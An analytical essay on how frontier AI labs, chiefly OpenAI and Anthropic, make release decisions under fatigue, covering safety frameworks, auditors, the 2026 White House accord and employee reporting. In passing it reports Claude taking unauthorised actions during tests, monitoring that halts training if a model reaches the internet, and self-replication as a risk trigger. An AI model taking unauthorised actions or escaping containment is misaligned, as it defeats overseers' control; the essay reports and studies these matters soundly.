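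The advisory group also depends on the people who test the models. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. The company has been revising the framework since August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

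Since November, OpenAI has had training jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The stop doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, or on anyone being awake. Release decisions are harder to automate because monitoring cannot detect a weak safety argument.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires an internal governance body to accept the safety argument for a model that has reached a critical level of ability before the company releases it. A committee is less vulnerable than a single executive to one person's poor sleep, but its members may all be tired from working towards the same launch.

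### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy relies on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. For each report, staff experts assess the models for catastrophic risks and write a draft, which colleagues check for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release.

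The two decision-makers make their decision before sharing it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose most of the board's members. Two exhausted people could therefore approve a poor assessment without anyone else's consent. The policy also has no procedure for cases where the two disagree.

Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve a report themselves if "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger other companies' models already pose, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this requirement as an additional commitment for special cases. The requirement brings in people who are probably better rested, but someone must first recognise that the argument depends on marginal risk. That judgment may fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy and is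 one of the two people whose decision the board is supposed to check.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts who draft the Risk Report |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else can intervene | Board committee, which can delay a launch | Board and Trust, which must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
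| What a dangerous ability triggers | Safeguards that leaders consider sufficient | A delay in some cases, depending on what competitors are doing |

Publishing reports on a fixed schedule helps tired staff because they can do much of the reasoning in weeks when no launch is due. But the last report doesn't cover a model released after it. If that model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis of the model's risks at release, and the people writing it will be working to the launch date.

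Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that too much is missing, so catching an omission does not depend on one person being alert. The Trust can also demand a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. However, reviewers get the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the officer have already decided, unless marginal risk was important. Anthropic says it hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust look at a report.

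Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by its AI model Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude doesn't get tired, but it is an odd choice because the report assesses whether Claude itself is dangerous.

### The 2026 rewrite

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

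Anthropic's reason is that a promise to stop could backfire. If one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic would then delay until it matched them.

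Both promises require Anthropic's leaders to judge what rivals have built in secret and how well those rivals protect it, whereas the old promise required them to judge only their own models. An exhausted executive who is unsure about a competitor can reasonably conclude that neither situation applies and go ahead with a release. This is the wrong default for tired decision-makers, because doubt leads to a release instead of a delay.

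GovAI notes that the new reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Supporters can call this honesty, and a warning issued with a release may help persuade governments to act, but it does not make that release safer.

*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Techkoll's Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. It also reports that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

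Anthropic has been more cautious since the rewrite than the text requires. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

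Executives who can start a pause at their own discretion can also end it that way, unless the company sets conditions for ending it. Anthropic set such conditions after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Leaders had to be alert enough to start the reassignment, but afterwards teams kept working on security by default until they met the criteria.

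### Auditors and legal duties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
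3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

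The accord could help with fatigue mainly because the auditor reports to directors as well as executives. If a chief executive is too tired to take a finding seriously, a director who has not spent the month preparing a launch may still act on it. An auditor could also discover that employees can skip a review, as someone did at xAI, whose owner, Musk, signed the accord. But auditors assess whether controls work in general, so they will not stop a bad decision the night before a launch unless they also have to approve each release.

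The companies also have little to lose by ignoring the accord. Faisal notes that it carries no penalties for missing the deadline, and Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed on the deadline on 3 December, leaving four weeks to choose an auditor. An auditor who depends on the company for income may be reluctant to criticise it. Anthropic's policy sets a stricter standard for its own outside reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue.

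Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the labs with access much like an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. They could notice that a team had dropped half its tests to meet a deadline, which an auditor who arrives later might miss. They would be more useful if they could take concerns directly to the board.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. The document covers how the company detects, investigates and reports serious incidents, who is responsible for managing risk, and how the company approves changes to the framework itself.

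A duty to report applies however tired leaders are, but somebody must first recognise an incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting a test continue, and a reporting law would not have corrected that advice. Such a law could help later, because outsiders who read the report may ask why the staff let the test run.

### Employees who speak up

An employee who notices an exhausted leader's mistake can help correct it if someone else will listen. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report possible violations anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting, and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. In February 2026, it added a way for employees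 to ask informally whether something might break the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each full Risk Report. All staff with ordinary clearance received it until July, when Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive. Two hundred readers should still be enough if they act independently. If each had only a 2% chance of spotting and reporting a serious flaw, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one did. In practice, many might assume that a colleague had already spoken up, or defer to the experts who wrote the report.

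A bigger problem is that complaints can reach the board too slowly. The board gets a summary every quarter, and hears about a complaint promptly only after the company has confirmed it and found a material safety risk. A complaint made on Wednesday might not reach a director before a launch on Friday. A lab could let any complaint about an imminent release go to the board the same day, although some of these complaints would be weak.

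Written protections also help less if people are still afraid to speak up, and safety staff dismissed by OpenAI said their former colleagues were. California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but if an employee is dismissed for reporting one, a legal remedy comes too late to affect the release they were worried about.

### Why labs want room for judgment

Fixed rules can be wrong, and they soon go out of date in a field that moves this fast. Early versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls for future levels of ability, an approach the company now calls "overly rigid". In 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not require them. Keeping the automatic trigger would have made staff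 spend time on the wrong danger.

Numeric thresholds also require judgment. Anthropic counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if one year brings as much progress as two years would have before, and if AI plausibly caused much of the increase. It revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Rules can cause the rushed work they are meant to prevent. Anthropic's rules used to require it to repeat its main safety tests every three months. One round finished three days late, and the company says the extra time produced better tests. Meeting the deadline would probably also have meant longer hours. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

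These are good reasons to revise rules, but they do not show that tired leaders should decide case by case. An exhausted chief executive who has a list of controls only has to check whether each one exists, whereas judging a written argument that the risk is low requires noticing what is missing. Sleep experiments suggest that tired people can follow a clear argument but struggle to recognise that the situation has changed.

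A lab could let any senior leader be stricter than the rules immediately, as Anthropic was in November, but require more people and more time to relax a rule. Suppose a test on Thursday shows that a model due to launch on Monday has crossed a threshold that requires two more weeks of work. The chief executive thinks the threshold is out of date and may be right. She could ask the board's committee for an exemption, but it would require written reasons and take effect only after 72 hours, which would give everyone involved a chance to sleep.

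Leaders could get around this by changing the rule. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Trust, so a tired chief executive cannot rewrite it alone. But the company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and it may publish a new version as late as the day that version takes effect. A lab could wait a month before weakening any rule but apply stricter rules immediately. A rule that was too strict by mistake might then delay a harmless model by a few weeks.
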